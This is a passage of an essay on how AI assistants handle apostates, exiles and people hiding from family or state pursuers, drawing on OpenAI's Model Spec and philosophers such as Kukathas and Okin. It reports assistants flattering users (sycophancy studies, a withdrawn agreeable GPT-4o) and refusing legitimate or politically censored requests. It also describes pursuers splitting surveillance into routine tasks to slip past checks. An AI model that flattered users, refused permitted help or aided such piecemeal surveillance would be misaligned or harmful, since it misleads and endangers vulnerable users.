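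Yadav and colleagues count any refusal of the milder version as censorship, since naming a topic can't hurt anyone. That seems fair, but the fall from 37.4% to 7.0% for GPT-4o doesn't prove that the other refusals were about harm, because a model can agree to take questions about Tibet and then refuse to answer them. Refusals of the blunt prompts are also hard to interpret, because some were probably justified. Naseh and colleagues tested what appears to be an earlier version of the same Chinese collection and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of it. Many of the prompts in that collection were unsafe regardless of their politics.

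All of these models are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It had already changed its guidance on refusals in September 2025, with the aim of making replies more helpful and more open about where the limits are, and a March 2026 update was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends". No study of comparable size seems to have repeated these tests on 2026 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the exile would encounter today. The patterns may last longer, because the laws behind some of them are still in force.

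He can partly protect himself by asking assistants from companies in different countries, or asking in another language, and comparing the answers. This is worse advice for the young woman, because she would have to delete every extra attempt from a shared phone.

When a law limits an answer, the assistant should admit that something is missing, as OpenAI has promised to do. If a user shares a phone with her brothers, the notice should not reveal that she asked about apostasy. The assistant could write "Local rules limit what I can cover here," so that she knows to look elsewhere.

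### Criticism of religion, and users who are under 18

These studies concern politics, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on criticism of religion. An assistant's rules give some idea of where it would have difficulty. OpenAI forbids hateful content aimed at people because of their religion but allows criticism of practices. In one of its examples, the assistant should write a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and transgender people is harmful.

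People who have left a religion in anger don't always separate criticism of its teachings from attacks on its believers. If the young woman writes, "They taught me at six that my best friend would burn in hell, and they're all liars", an assistant might see this as an attack on believers and refuse to polish it. It should instead offer to keep the criticism of the teaching and drop the claim that everyone who holds it is a liar. It also has to warn her that the detail about her friend could help her brothers recognise who wrote the post.

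A younger apostate may find it harder to get help. Under OpenAI's principles for teenagers, added in December 2025, the assistant should refuse to take part in "any efforts to conceal harm" and, when there is a credible risk, encourage the involvement of parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals. This is sound for a boy who is hiding an eating disorder, but involving parents could be the most dangerous advice available for a 16-year-old whose father has threatened to kill any child who leaves the religion. The wording allows the assistant to suggest a teacher or a doctor instead, and in her case it should. An assistant could also apply the rules for teenagers to an adult by mistake. In the stalking study, Gemini mistook a user for a child.

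### When the pursuer does the asking

A relative can easily pose as a concerned friend. The young woman's brother could write, "I'm worried about a friend who has stopped coming to prayers. How can I tell if she's planning to leave?" He might even believe he is worried about her. The survivor chatbots Ruth and Aimee often answered people who seemed to be abusers, and a pursuer who chooses his words carefully would be harder to recognise.

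A government can use an AI assistant to monitor an exile without a cover story if it splits the work into routine requests. An officer can ask for a translation of one post, a summary of fifty more, code to collect new ones each morning and a template for the weekly report, all without mentioning the exile.

Pursuers already use AI assistants, as in the state surveillance operations that Anthropic disrupted. Those cases can't show how common this is, because a provider can report only what it notices. The assistant may have helped a pursuer for months before the provider bans the account. The pursuer can then open another account or download a model that no company monitors.

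### What OpenAI's rules say about private information and intent

An earlier OpenAI announcement says the company's models should never provide detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec also tells them not to give out private information about people, even if it is available online. That last condition is the important one for people in hiding. A woman's new employer may have put her photograph on its website, a running club may have published her finishing time, and a neighbour may have tagged her at a street party. Anyone could find each of these, but a pursuer searching on his own may never put them together. AI agents now do that searching for a few dollars a person.

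OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The privacy rule has therefore probably survived, though its wording may have changed.

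One exception in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec could help a pursuer, because it lets the assistant reorganise sensitive material that the user supplies. In OpenAI's example, the user supplies a directory of former students, and the assistant should extract names, class years and phone numbers, assuming that the user is entitled to have the file. OpenAI reasons that the user already holds the information and could sort it with other tools. This reasoning is convincing for a short directory but much less so for 40,000 posts by exiles, because reading and sorting them is most of the pursuer's work. The assistant may not add new sensitive details under this exception, so it shouldn't put real names to the accounts. OpenAI also commits to never letting its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, but an assistant can respect that only if it realises what the posts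 are for.

Under the Model Spec, an assistant asked for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should calculate it. If the user says they want help building the bomb, the assistant should refuse, even though the calculation is the same. When the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should assume the best and help. It should never ask about the user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

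That ban on screening questions makes sense here, because a pursuer would lie and a frightened user might give up or type out the secret she needs to protect. The assistant can still ask who else uses the phone, because it needs the answer to give suitable advice.

### Judging the act instead of the person

If the assistant can't find out who is asking, it can consider what the answer would do. Helping a user hide mostly affects the user, while helping a user find someone affects a person who isn't in the conversation and hasn't agreed to anything. The guidance for staff who chat online with abuse survivors makes much the same distinction, telling them to answer questions but reveal nothing about anyone else.

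A little arithmetic shows why this works better than guessing who is honest. Let *p* be the share of people sending a certain request who are pursuers. Let *b* be the good that an answer does for an honest user, and *h* the extra harm that it does in a pursuer's hands. Answering does more good than harm on average if

(1 − p) × b > p × h, which is the same as p < b / (b + h).

Suppose that each of two answers is worth 10 to an honest user (all the numbers here are invented). The first is advice on clearing a browser history, which gives a pursuer very little, so *h*, the harm from answering a pursuer, is 1. The assistant should then answer unless more than 10/11 of the people asking, or 91%, are pursuers. The second reveals where a woman is living, which could get her killed, so *h* is 500. The assistant should then answer only if fewer than 10/510 of the people asking, or about 2%, are pursuers.

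Nobody knows what share of either request comes from pursuers. But that share would have to be extraordinarily high to justify refusing the first request, and very low to justify answering the second. Some people will object to weighing a life against other users' convenience at all. They would set the limit for the second request at zero, so they would also refuse it.

When a request could come from a pursuer, the assistant should consider how much harm its answer would add. A father who has his daughter's phone learns nothing new from an explanation of where the browser keeps its history, but a stranger who has only her first name might learn a great deal from a list of women's shelters near her last known address.

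The assistant should still consider what users say about themselves, but it shouldn't give every statement equal weight. Anyone can type "I'm her brother and I only want to help," so the assistant shouldn't agree to anything extra because of it. A user who writes "When I find her, she'll regret it" has little reason to make that up, and it counts against him. After that message, the assistant should stop helping with anything connected to her, including tasks it would normally do.

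### "Find everything online about me"

A search for their own personal information online is one of the most useful things a person at risk can ask for. Before a young woman leaves her community, she needs to know whether an old school page shows her face or a forgotten account lists her friends. But if her brother makes the same request using her name, he gets a file on her. The assistant runs the same search in both cases, and the word "me" doesn't prove that the user is the person being searched for.

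Identity checks are an imperfect remedy. The provider could send a code to the user's phone and search only if the user enters it. That would stop a stranger, but not a user's brothers if they can read codes sent to the family phone. Asking for an identity card would exclude people who fled without one, and would attach a legal name to an account the user may have opened to stay anonymous.

The assistant can help without doing the search itself by explaining what to look for, such as old usernames, photographs, public records and posts by relatives, and how to ask a website to remove a page. The user can then search on a safer device and describe the results in general terms, and the assistant can tell her which results matter most. Removing a page that gives her current town is urgent if she is staying there. If she is about to leave, this may be less important than keeping her next town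 off the internet.

This takes her longer than an automatic search would, and she may miss something. A brother could follow the same steps, but the assistant wouldn't collect the information for him. A provider might reasonably make an exception for a user who has already shown that they control a website or public profile, and search only for what is linked to it. This could help the exile, who publishes under his own name, but it would do little for someone whose safety depends on having no public profile.

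### "My sister left our community, help me reach her"

A man asking about a sister who ran away may be the only one in the family who sides with her, and she may miss him badly. He may equally be the person she ran from, or a decent brother whose parents will read whatever he finds out.

The assistant should decline to help find her, whether by working out which city she is in from a photograph, suggesting where women like her usually go, or writing to her friends under a pretext. It can help him write a letter, which he could send to an address she has used with him before, or give to a friend or an organisation who can pass it on without revealing whether they know where she is. The letter should be true, make no demands and leave her free not to answer.

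An honest brother loses something when an assistant refuses to help him find his sister, and the assistant shouldn't deny that. But she normally knows where her family lives, so she can still get in touch if he doesn't find her, whereas she can't undo it if someone helps him find her.

A letter can still do harm. Messages like "Mum is dying, come home" have brought many people back to homes they had good reason to avoid. The assistant can't check whether the mother is ill, so it should leave out pressure to travel and suggest a phone call instead. If the user mentions that his sister has blocked him or asked him not to write, the assistant should also decline to write the letter.

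The reasoning about who can contact whom doesn't apply if she isn't free to make contact, perhaps because she is a child or somebody is holding her. The assistant should then send him to the police or a missing-persons organisation. In some countries the police will confirm that an adult is safe without telling her family where she is. But where apostasy is a crime, a missing-person report could start a manhunt, so the assistant should consider which country she is in before recommending one.

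### A fugitive who asks how to disappear

The distinction seems to give the wrong answer when a man wanted for stabbing his neighbour asks how to stop people tracing his phone. He is hiding himself, so the assistant should apparently help.

If a user asking for privacy advice mentions his part in a stabbing, the assistant refuses under OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour. If he doesn't mention it, he gets the same general advice as everyone else, which is uncomfortable but probably right. The advice is in any printed guide, and withholding it from everyone would hurt many people in danger and stop far fewer criminals.

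The bigger problem is that some fugitives have done nothing wrong. If the young woman writes, "Leaving my religion is a crime here and the police are looking for me", she has made clear that she wants to evade the law. The rule doesn't define "illicit", and an assistant that read it literally would refuse her. It would be punishing her for honesty, since it would have answered if she hadn't mentioned the police. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also default to doing nothing when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. An assistant that saw a conflict between preventing imminent harm and not assisting a crime might therefore leave her without an answer.

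The assistant has to judge the law as well as the act. It should treat hiding from punishment for belief or peaceful criticism as a matter of safety, but not hiding from a murder charge. Governments know this and often charge critics with fraud, terrorism or tax offences, so the charge alone doesn't show whether a case is political. An exile who says he is wanted for embezzlement and that the case is political may be telling the truth, but an actual embezzler could say the same.

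The assistant can't judge the case, but it can direct both men to people who can. It can explain how to find a criminal defence lawyer, contest extradition and apply for asylum. The Refugee Convention excludes people if there are serious reasons to think they committed a serious non-political crime before arriving, so officials will examine that question. The assistant can also help either man secure his accounts against thieves. It should decline to help with forging documents, destroying evidence or evading a particular search, at least where it can't tell which man it is talking to. That refusal may be disastrous for a political fugitive who is about to be arrested, and it is the clearest case in which judging the act denies an innocent person the help he needs.

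An assistant should be more careful with a parent who asks how to disappear with a child than with an adult leaving alone, because the parent would be hiding someone else too. She may be saving her daughter from a forced marriage, or taking her from a father who has done nothing wrong. The assistant can give her emergency numbers, suggest shelters that take children, and explain urgent legal steps such as a protection order, but it shouldn't plan a secret border crossing.

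### Where judging the act fails

Information about how people hide can also help someone catch them. When the young woman asks what might give her away, a good answer mentions missing documents, cash withdrawals and a sudden interest in bus timetables. Her father could pose as her, ask the same question and get a list of things to watch for. The assistant can reduce this risk by asking what she plans to do next and giving advice only about that step. If she is going to copy her passport, she needs to know how to put it back before anyone misses it, and a complete list of warning signs would help her father more than her.

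Her brother can also pretend to be her. He might pick up her phone and type, "Remind me what we decided about Thursday." Telling users about their own plans is normally harmless, but if the assistant has saved her escape plan, it will reveal it to him, even if she deleted the conversation. The assistant can't prevent this by judging the request. This is another reason not to save such plans, and the assistant should decline to repeat any that it did save. She may find that irritating if she forgets a detail such as the bus time.

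The exile may suspect that a member of his group is reporting to the embassy, and ask the assistant to compare the members' writing with an informer's leaked report. He is a victim of surveillance and has a serious reason to ask, but the hospital would use the same comparison to identify the accountant, and a wrong match could lead the group to punish somebody innocent. The assistant should decline to name anyone and help him limit the damage. Whoever the informer is, the group could stop sharing relatives' names and travel dates with people who don't need them.

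Work split into small pieces is the hardest problem, because the assistant can't tell from a single translated post whether the user is monitoring someone. OpenAI acknowledges that some misuse depends on what people do with a text afterwards, and says it handles this mainly through its wider systems. A provider can see, for example, that one account has submitted posts by the same 300 exiles every morning for two months. But to notice this pattern, it has to keep and examine conversations, which the young woman and the accountant have most reason to fear. It could limit the intrusion by checking for volume and repetition first, and letting staff read messages only when the pattern looks like monitoring.

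Even then, the provider will sometimes ban the wrong people. The exile's colleagues may collect thousands of posts to document how government accounts harass them, and to the provider that looks much like a government collecting posts by exiles. A ban would cut off their access to the assistant while they are being harassed. They need a way to appeal to a person who understands the difference and won't ask them to prove their innocence by naming everyone they are protecting.

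## Respect for a community and the right to leave it

Suppose the young woman decides not to leave home yet and asks, "Should I tell my mother I don't believe any more?" One assistant might answer that faith and family are inseparable in her culture, so she should take her doubts to a religious elder. But the elder might report her to the police. Another assistant might tell her that she has no duty to stay silent, but she can't take back what she tells her mother. Both assistants have relied on a general idea about her culture without asking what her mother is like.

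### Courtesy, knowledge and deference

When people want an assistant to respect a culture, they may mean courtesy, knowledge or deference. People often use an argument for one of these to justify another.

Courtesy means not mocking what people believe or treating their faith as an illness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that this matters because we form our identities partly through how others see us. A demeaning picture of a group can therefore harm its members. That can include someone who has left, because her mother still believes and she may still love the festivals.

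Good advice depends on how the user's community works, including whether anyone would notice if she missed a fast, whether an unmarried woman can rent a room there, and whether elders keep secrets. An assistant without this knowledge may give advice that would be fine in Toronto but disastrous where she lives.

Cultural deference means letting a community's norms govern what an assistant tells a member or helps them do. An assistant defers if it won't tell a woman how to rent a room because daughters in her community live at home until they marry.

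Deference to a community looks odd in other settings. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to withhold the whistleblowing rules from the accountant because his hospital had a strong culture of loyalty. A defender of deference could reply that a religion shapes who a person is in a way that an employer doesn't. That is a good reason for the assistant to take more care in how it talks about a religion, but it doesn't explain why other believers should decide what a member may know.

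OpenAI set a similar limit on what local versions of ChatGPT may change. Unless the law requires more changes, they may override only the company's lowest-ranking instructions, called guidelines, such as the one against swearing.

### Freedom for groups, if members can leave

In *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?* (2001), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that a state shouldn't try to make an illiberal group more liberal, provided its members acquiesce in its ways and are free to leave.

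Kukathas doesn't think that groups have rights of their own. In his view, the state owes them no subsidies and no exemptions from criminal law, and a group that loses its members' loyalty may die out. But he considers a member's right to leave inalienable. In a passage quoted in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006), he calls it "the individual's only fundamental right" and says it holds whether or not the community recognises it.

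His main reason is distrust of power. A government strong enough to reform a community can also do it great harm, and the people who run governments tend to serve their own interests. He gives the example of Australian officials who took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their parents and placed them with white foster families. Most of these officials meant well, and the practice began to end only in the 1970s.

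### Who is able to leave

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, thought this left the weakest members unprotected. Kukathas refuses to give groups special privileges partly because their leaders and ordinary members may want different things. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), Okin replies that this is also a reason not to leave ordinary members alone with their leaders. Women may acquiesce because they lack power, or because they have learned since early childhood that they matter less.

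They also disagree about forced marriage. Kukathas would have the state annul the marriage if the bride appeals. Okin says parents would learn from this that they may coerce their daughters "if they can get away with it", since a family can make it very hard for a daughter to appeal to anyone.

Okin returned to the subject in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). As Song (2006) explains in *Religious freedom vs. sex equality*, Okin held that the people who most need to leave are the least able to. Girls in such groups are more likely than boys to get a poor education, to learn to defer to others, and to enter early or arranged marriages that they can't get out of.

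Kukathas concedes much of this. Asked whether his theory tolerates such inequalities of power, he answers "inescapably yes". But he points out that dismissing a woman's preferences as the product of her upbringing also takes away her voice. He adds that a court can free a bride who was forced, but can do little for one who marries a man she doesn't want because she believes it is her duty.

Later writers took up the problem of "minorities within minorities", people whom a minority group may itself mistreat. Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, describes an inference behind the view that the right to leave is enough protection. By this reasoning, if nothing objectively prevents a woman from leaving and she stays despite harsh treatment, the state should conclude that she values membership more than an end to that treatment.

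Fagan answers that having a right is different from being able to use it. He describes three things that can hold a person back: a ban on what she wants to do, a penalty for doing it, and the loss of her sense of who she is. His main example is a study of Hindustani wives in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. They had the same legal right to divorce as other Dutch wives. But if they used it, they could lose their place in the community, and their parents might not take them back because of the shame. Many had also grown up believing that marriage made them mature women. Fagan accepts that some women do leave and build good lives.

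### Testing the arguments on the young woman

These philosophers mostly write about minorities in liberal countries, where someone who leaves a group can join a wider society whose law protects her. But the young woman's state punishes apostasy. Kukathas requires that members be free to leave, and she is not, so a provider can't use his theory to justify deferring to her community. On his account, no authority may force her to remain a member.

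She still goes to prayers, and her brothers would probably take that as acceptance. But the inference Weinstock describes applies only when nothing prevents her from leaving, and she faces a criminal law and has no money of her own.

Okin's account only partly fits the young woman. Having no income makes her dependent, but she may be well educated, and nobody has mentioned a marriage. A reply to Okin in Boston Review argues that the right to leave isn't enough for girls whose education has left them unable to question the practices they grew up with. The young woman has already questioned her community's practices. An assistant that treated her as too conditioned to know her own mind would make the mistake Kukathas warns about.

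Fagan's three constraints are the most useful for an assistant, because each calls for a different kind of help.

| What holds her back | How it affects her | How an assistant can help |
|---|---|---|
| A ban | Her country punishes apostasy | Explain the law and where it stops applying |
| A penalty | She could lose her home or face violence | Help her judge the danger and prepare before anyone notices |
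| Loss of identity | She would no longer be the daughter her parents think they have | Help her work out which parts of her old life she could keep |

Kukathas's distrust of power also supports having an assistant tell her what she can do, and counts against pushing her to do it. An assistant can't arrest anyone or take a child away, so explaining her options gives power to her rather than to an authority. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and if it nudged them all towards one idea of how a daughter should treat her parents, a single tradition would dominate in the way he fears.

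### What human rights law protects

Under Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion or belief. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty from 1966, is less explicit. Its Article 18 protects the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion or belief of one's choice, because several states had objected to the word "change". It also forbids coercion that would impair that freedom.

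The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interpreted "have or adopt" in its General Comment 22 of 1993 as including the right to change one's religion, become an atheist, or keep the religion one has. States may sometimes limit how people practise a religion, for reasons such as public safety, but they may not limit belief itself. No one may force a person to reveal their beliefs, so the young woman has a right both to her unbelief and to keep it secret.

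Article 18 also protects parents' liberty to give their children a religious education that fits the parents' convictions. That liberty might be relevant if she were ten, but she is 22 and an adult.

International law recognises a person's right to stop believing in a religion, but that right doesn't keep her safe at home. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds states, and some joined it with reservations. The Maldives, for example, puts its constitution ahead of Article 18, which protects freedom of religion, and that constitution bars non-Muslims from becoming citizens. An assistant should therefore tell a user who has left her religion that international law recognises her right to do so, but that her local police may still arrest her.

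### Whether these norms are neutral

Critics object that the right to change religion treats faith as a private opinion that an individual can revise, an idea that suits some forms of Christianity better than traditions in which religion also governs family, law and belonging. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration, and one of its objections was to the clause containing this right. According to Kukathas, the philosopher Bhikhu Parekh makes a similar complaint that Okin treats certain liberal ideas as self-evident when they have only a limited place in a morally diverse world.

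The critics are partly right, because a rule that lets a member leave against the group's wishes favors the member. But deferring to the group isn't neutral either, because someone like a 22-year-old daughter with no income rarely gets to decide the community's norms.

Disagreement about these norms also does not simply divide the West from everyone else. In 1948 Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, cited the Quran to defend the freedom to change religion. He belonged to the Ahmadi movement, which Pakistan later declared non-Muslim, so other Muslims might not accept him as their spokesman. This shows how hard it is to say who represents a religion. Okin cites the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing, where activists from poorer countries helped secure a statement that states must protect human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". In *Liberalism's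 Sacred Cow*, Bhabha criticises Okin for portraying minority cultures as "monolithic".

The right also protects people who want to stay. A convert whose atheist parents threaten to throw her out for praying has the same claim as the young woman, and an assistant should help her just as readily.

### How answers change with language and stated beliefs

An assistant may defer to a culture even if no one decided that it should. If it infers from a user's language or country what answer people there supposedly want, it could give two women with the same problem different advice.

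The tests described earlier found that refusals and safety advice differed between languages, but a 2023 study of opinions found that translating questions didn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to the views of people who speak the language. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic put questions from international surveys to a language model and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told it to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers became more like those of people there, but sometimes seemed to rest on stereotypes.

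So an assistant that replies in fluent Arabic or Bengali may still give American opinions, and one that tries to sound local may caricature local ones. Neither is a good basis for telling the young woman how her father will react.

Assistants also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models biographies of invented users and asked questions about politics and philosophy. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would favour. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants and found that they praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. The assistants also often abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. One cause seems to be training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with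 them to a correct one.

These studies used models that are now old, and they didn't test religious doubt. If the same habit applies to it, an assistant could push one person in opposite directions. It might encourage her to return to the faith when she writes "I feel so guilty for doubting", then encourage her to walk out after a row with her brothers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too agreeable, and later said it had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. An impulsive announcement could be very dangerous for someone whose family may turn violent.

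She can partly guard against this by asking what could go wrong with a plan instead of whether it is a good one. The assistant should point out what could go wrong even if she doesn't ask. Before it supports a step she can't undo, it should give her the best reason against taking that step.

### What users of a Muslim browser want

Believers may want technology that fits their faith. *Imagining a Muslim Internet* (Taposhi, Niloy and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people in Bangladesh who use Kahf, a web browser that blurs immodest pictures and blocks gambling, pornography and other content its makers consider un-Islamic.

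Most participants wanted protection without being shut in, an ideal that Taposhi and colleagues describe as a protected default with a door in it. One man said that if he needed something the protected space didn't offer, he would go "outside that door". Another, who strongly supports the browser, worried that too much restriction would start to look like control. A student feared that on a Muslim internet she would learn only about Muslims. A few favoured a fully separate system and accepted that it might be slower.

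The browser's religious label alone didn't determine whether they trusted it. Some installed it because scholars had vouched for it, while others checked who had built it or distrusted all branding, Islamic or not. One woman, a firm believer, argued that a religious name can make people drop their guard. Several described the browser as an aid to self-discipline, and one put its contribution at about 10%.

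All 16 participants had chosen to use Kahf, and most were students or graduates, so they don't represent Bangladeshi Muslims in general. The study also didn't cover AI assistants or people who had left Islam. Even so, it suggests that a company can't assume devout users want it to stop them from leaving.

But the person who chooses the filter may not be the only one it affects. One man said his parents and younger brother sometimes used his phone, and he wanted to protect them from bad content. Another user said Kahf also blocks anti-Islamic material. If the young woman's brother installed something similar on the family phone, she might lose access to a forum for people who have left the religion, and trying to bypass the filter could expose her.

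A faith-aligned assistant could respect both the community and the right to leave it. By default, it could answer from scripture, recommend religious counsellors and avoid jokes about the prophets. It would still give a full answer to anyone who asked about danger at home, including about leaving. If its makers don't want to offer that, the assistant should at least say that it doesn't cover the subject, so that the user knows to ask elsewhere.

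### Assuming the worst about a community

An assistant can also fail by treating a religious family as an abusive one. For example, a user might mention that her parents expect her home by nine and want her to marry within the faith, and the assistant might start talking about coercive control. Some families with those rules are dangerous, but most are only strict. If the assistant treats a curfew as abuse, she may stop listening before it tells her something she needs to know.

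The same message may not mean what an outsider sees in it. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf to school to reassure conservative parents and to show white boys how they expected to be treated. They were using a tradition to change their position within it, which people who saw only submission missed. An assistant that offered such a girl help with escaping would insult her without helping her.

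Insults can also strengthen the people she is arguing with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political theorist Cécile Laborde, who argues that France's ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged some parents to move their daughters to religious ones. Members of a group under attack may "close ranks around the denigrated practice". If her brother reads a chat in which the assistant calls his religion barbaric, he will have evidence that outsiders are turning her against the family.

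Some believers also have good reason to see contempt as a threat. Rifat and colleagues describe fake videos from the Covid-19 pandemic that accused Indian Muslims of deliberately spreading the virus. People attacked Muslims and boycotted their shops. A young man from such a community may doubt his religion and still be afraid of giving its enemies another argument against it.

Urging someone to break with their family can be wrong even when the family is doing them real harm. In *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, Cannold retells Okin's story of a 17-year-old Indian student whose parents were forcing her to marry before she could finish school. The student said the decision tormented her and had ruined her plans, but when a teacher suggested she might resist, she bristled and replied, "In our religion, we have to think of our parents first".

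An assistant shouldn't tell this girl that she has been brainwashed, but it also shouldn't treat her reply as final, because she is 17 and describes herself as tormented. It should tell her plainly that nobody is entitled to force her to marry, where she could get help, and that she can change her mind later. Then it should help with whatever she is willing to try, such as asking an aunt to persuade her parents to wait until she has her diploma. If it insisted that she resist, she would probably stop talking to it, and it couldn't mention the helpline again.

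Love for their family can keep people from leaving more than fear of it does. Kukathas (2012) opens *Exit, freedom, and gender* with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini wrote in Java in 1899. She thought she could break with the old traditions, but not with "the love I have for those who gave me life". By leaving, she would have lost something she valued that no law or shelter could restore.

Many people who criticise a community do not want to leave it. A woman may want her temple to let women join its committee. The exile criticises his government because he loves his country, and the accountant may want to keep working at an honest hospital. These users need help with arguments that will persuade insiders. An assistant could help the woman find passages in her temple's own texts or examples of other temples that have changed, and work out which committee member to approach first. A general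 essay on equality would probably help her less, and might make her seem like an outsider.

The assistant should also avoid being too polite. If a user writes that her father held a knife to her throat when she missed prayers, the assistant should call what he did violence and help her get safe. Saying so isn't an attack on her religion, since many believers would be horrified too.

### Two answers to one message

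Suppose the young woman writes, "I stopped believing two years ago. I love my family and don't want to lose them, but pretending makes me feel sick. What should I do?"

An assistant that sees only oppression might reply:

> You're describing religious trauma. You deserve to live authentically, and people who truly love you will accept you. I suggest telling your family that you won't take part in a belief system built on fear, and being ready to step away from anyone who can't respect that.

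This advice diagnoses a condition from three sentences and insults her parents' faith, even though it sounds supportive. The claim about love is false, because a father can love his daughter and still panic, beat her or take her to the police. The advice also relies on assumptions from another culture, since stepping away is much easier for someone with a salary and a flat. Worst of all, it urges her to reveal the secret she keeps to stay safe, and it ignores that she doesn't want to lose her parents.

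A better reply might be:

> Other people who use this phone can see this chat, so you may want to delete it afterwards. You don't have to decide anything tonight. I'd wait before telling anyone, because you can't take it back and I don't know how they would react. Has anyone in your family stopped practising, and if so, what happened to them? Some people in your position stay and keep it private, some eventually tell one person they trust, and some leave. I can help you think through any of these, or just the part that makes you feel sick.

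The advice in this reply would protect her if her family were dangerous, but it doesn't call them dangerous. The assistant asks for one fact that could change the advice, and mentions leaving without recommending it. It also addresses her distress about pretending, which she may be able to ease while she stays. For example, she might find the prayers less sickening if she thought of them as time with her mother rather than as a lie.

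She may find it disappointing, because people who are unhappy often want to hear what to do, and the rousing answer gives her that. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT shouldn't decide for users whether to break up with a partner, but should help them think it through. The same approach makes sense for leaving a family or a religion, where the break is often harder to repair.

### What knowledge of a culture should change

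Risk estimates should change first, but facts about a user's family can matter more than facts about her country. Suppose that one in ten families in her area would turn violent if a daughter said she had stopped believing (the figure is invented). Her own family probably wouldn't, but a 10% chance is high enough for the assistant to advise her to keep quiet until she has somewhere to go.

Suppose she mentions a cousin who left the religion and still comes to dinner. If peaceful families are nine times as likely as violent ones to have such a guest, the odds of violence fall from 1:9 to 1:81, or about a 1% chance. If she says instead that her uncles locked the cousin up, and that is nine times as likely in a violent family, the odds become even, or a 50% chance. People from the same country and religion can therefore face very different dangers, so the assistant does better to ask about relatives.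 It should still be careful with her answer, because a family may forgive in a nephew what it would never forgive in a daughter.

The assistant should also adapt its wording. It can use the community's own terms, avoid phrases that would alarm a relative who read them, and not assume that "independence" sounds good to the user. In some families, saying "I need to be near the university" will win her more freedom than saying "I need my own space".

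Knowledge of a community should mostly expand the options an assistant can suggest. Someone who knows the community may think of a respected aunt who can delay a wedding, a job in another city that parents would be proud of, or a stricter-looking hostel where nobody checks who prays. A general guide to leaving home would miss all three. Cultural knowledge can also help an assistant recognize when a standard suggestion is too dangerous for now, such as family counselling with a religious leader who must report apostates.

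In that case the assistant should explain the danger and let her decide. It shouldn't leave out an option because the community forbids it, since she can't consider one she doesn't know about. An assistant that thinks religion is harmful has no more right to hide the option of staying than her brothers have to hide the option of leaving.

The assistant may have good reasons to leave something out of a reply. If she is using the family phone, it might wait until she has a safer device to discuss routes out of the country. It should decline a plan that would expose someone else, such as another secret unbeliever. If she says, "Please stop talking about leaving, I'm not going," it should stop. It can still warn her if something she describes puts her in immediate danger. It should also help her with the life she has chosen, even if that means working out what to say when her mother asks why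 she was so quiet at prayers.
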